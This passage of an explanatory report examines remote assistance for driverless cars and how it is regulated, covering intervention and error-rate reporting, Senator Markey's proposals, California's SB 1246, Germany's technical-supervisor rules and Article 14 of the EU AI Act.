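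May Mobility's objection to comparing the figures is reasonable, but a regulator could address it by defining what to count. The regulator could count only answers that change what the car does, and report them per 1,000 miles along with the share that later prove wrong. This would also exclude the requests that Waymo's cars resolve themselves.

How often a remote agent's answer changes what a car does matters for safety because it determines how many errors a given error rate produces. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. If an agent's answer changes what a car does once every 1,000 miles and 1 percent of those answers are wrong, there are more than 40 wrong answers a week. If it happens every 100 miles, there are more than 400.

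The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. That may be true, but a car that often requests help is not necessarily less safe than one that rarely does, since the second may fail to detect that it needs help. Markey (2026) acknowledged in a letter to NHTSA that remote operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard. The public would need the error rate as well as the number of interventions to judge how well the safeguard works.

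### US federal rules in late 2026

When Markey's office published its findings in March 2026, no federal standard governed remote assistance, and each company decided how much latency was acceptable and what qualifications its agents needed. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and promised a bill with standards for agents' location and qualifications, latency and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). By early November, there was no public sign that he had introduced it. His separate AV Safety Data Act, announced in January, would make companies report miles driven, unplanned stops and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

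Federal agencies have been working on other parts of the problem. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. In September, the Department of Transportation published a national strategy that includes plans for a first step towards performance standards for driving software, but Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) notes that the strategy creates no binding obligations. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* describes a more concrete NHTSA proposal on lights and manual controls such as turn signals.

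Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that a House committee voted 12–11 in February to advance the SELF DRIVE Act, which would set federal rules for autonomous vehicles and restrict state and local regulation.

### California's new law

Since July 2026, California has required companies with driverless cars there to answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds. If emergency officials send a message closing off an area, the companies must direct their cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a broader law, Senate Bill 1246, on 30 September, but most of it does not apply until July 2028.

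According to Legal 500, the new law requires remote drivers to be in the US and to hold a licence valid in California. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that an earlier version would also have covered remote assistants and required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles. For a fleet of 3,000, that would mean 1,000 people on duty, about 14 times as many as Waymo had.

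Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill treated remote drivers and assistants alike despite their different tasks. The objection is sound on latency, because delay is much less of a problem for advice than for steering. It is less convincing on knowledge of local traffic rules, which an assistant needs to answer a question about a school bus. According to summaries of the final law by Legal 500 and the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, the bill's sponsor, the location and licence rules apply to remote drivers. If the final wording does not extend those rules to assistants, Waymo can keep its agents in the Philippines.

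The law also requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions. This would help in a surge like the one in San Francisco, but a car must still wait if no agent is free, even with a perfect connection. Companies will have to give the state quarterly records of crashes, immobilised cars and blocked roads, and the state will publish summaries for each company. Those figures should show how often cars get stuck, but not how often an agent's answer kept a car moving or sent it the wrong way. Cities and counties can seek up to $10,000 per vehicle if a car blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes.

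### Germany and the European Union

Germany regulates remote driving and remote supervision separately. An ordinance that took effect on 1 December 2025 allows remote driving on public roads for a five-year trial, in approved areas and with approved vehicles. It treats the person at the console much like a driver on board.

For self-driving cars, a 2021 law requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the car off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The car must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people and must instead enter a minimal risk condition. The car's keeper must also insure the supervisor against liability, which gives the supervisor some protection from bearing the financial costs of the system's failures.

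Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

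Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to most robotaxis, because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's vehicle approval rules. Lawmakers must take the article's requirements into account when they write new vehicle rules. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. A company could provide a stop button, a clear manual and a warning about automation bias, and its operators might still miss half of the machine's mistakes. Only a test that gives real operators deliberate errors to catch would reveal how many they miss.
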